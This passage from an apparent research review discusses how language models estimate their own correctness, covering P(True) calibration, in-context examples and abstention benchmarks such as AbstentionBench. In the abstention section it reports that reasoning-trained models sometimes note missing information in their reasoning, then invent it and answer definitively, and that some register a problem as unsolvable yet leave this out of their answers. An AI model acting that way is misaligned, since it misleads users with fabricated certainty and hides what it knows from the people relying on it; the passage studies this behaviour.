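Examples might bring out knowledge that a model already has of its limits, or they might give it new information about the task. The P(True) results fit a mixture of the two. Without examples from the task, the model could already rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, so the examples did not create that ability. They brought the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy, and for that the model may only need to see how often answers on the task are right.

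Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.80 are right 50% of the time, and answers with 0.50 are right 20% of the time. Dividing the odds of "True" by four corrects both, since 0.80 becomes 0.50 and 0.50 becomes 0.20. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does too. If the prompt contains 20 examples and only seven are labelled "True", the model could make such a shift without learning anything about its competence on a particular question. Examples with a misleading share of true answers would test this explanation, because they should make calibration worse if it is right.

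Other examples supply much more specific information, such as how a model did on related questions. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge the answers of Gemma 3 27B, and put five similar questions in the prompt, each with Gemma's answer and whether it was right. With these examples, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119, and AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The examples can't have revealed Qwen's knowledge of itself, since it was judging another model. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from such examples, and its AUROC fell slightly.

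A prompt can also help without containing any answers. Cheng and colleagues suspected that models give right and wrong answers similar confidence because they see each text alone, with nothing to compare it to. They added other unlabelled texts from the same task and asked the model to classify them all together. For Llama 3 8B, the F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.70, higher than the 0.63 it reached with ten labelled examples, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The model must have had much of the necessary knowledge already. But the extra texts still gave it some information about the task, such as what kinds of text to expect, so even this experiment doesn't isolate what the model already knew about its own limits.

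### Declining to answer

A model that knows its limits should be able to say "I don't know" or ask for missing information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models do this on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for her dog, and asks how much to give. The right response is to ask for the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

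How often models appropriately refused to answer ranged from nearly always on a set of questions with no known answer to almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones, although larger models were usually better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Assigning probabilities to four options leaves no way to indicate that a question has no answer, so good multiple-choice calibration gives little reason to expect a model to refuse when it should.

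Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two models trained this way abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from, even in mathematics and science. Some wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers. A model that fails to abstain may therefore still have information about its limits. Rewards for correct final answers are a plausible cause of the drop in abstention, because they give no credit for admitting doubt. In one series of training stages, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the stage with such rewards reduced abstention.

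These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. An automated judge classified responses as abstaining or not, and its labels matched people's on 88% of a sample. The fall after reasoning training is probably too consistent to result from the judge's errors.

Success at abstaining is also ambiguous, because a model can learn that questions about the meaning of life have no agreed answer and decline them all without knowing anything about itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) therefore uses questions that have a definite correct response but ask for something the model can't know, such as an event after its training or a number missing from a document. It scores restraint separately from how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and makes no claim about self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks the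 model in a separate turn whether it could have answered a question, so that the reasoning behind its answer influences the assessment less.

An operator can set a confidence threshold and withhold every answer below it, instead of leaving that decision to the model. This requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones on a reliable scale, but it doesn't require a theory of self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor of correctness on eight models' records. When at most 5% of the answers given could be wrong, using this predictor let the operator give 30.0% more of Llama 3 70B's answers than using Llama's own confidence.
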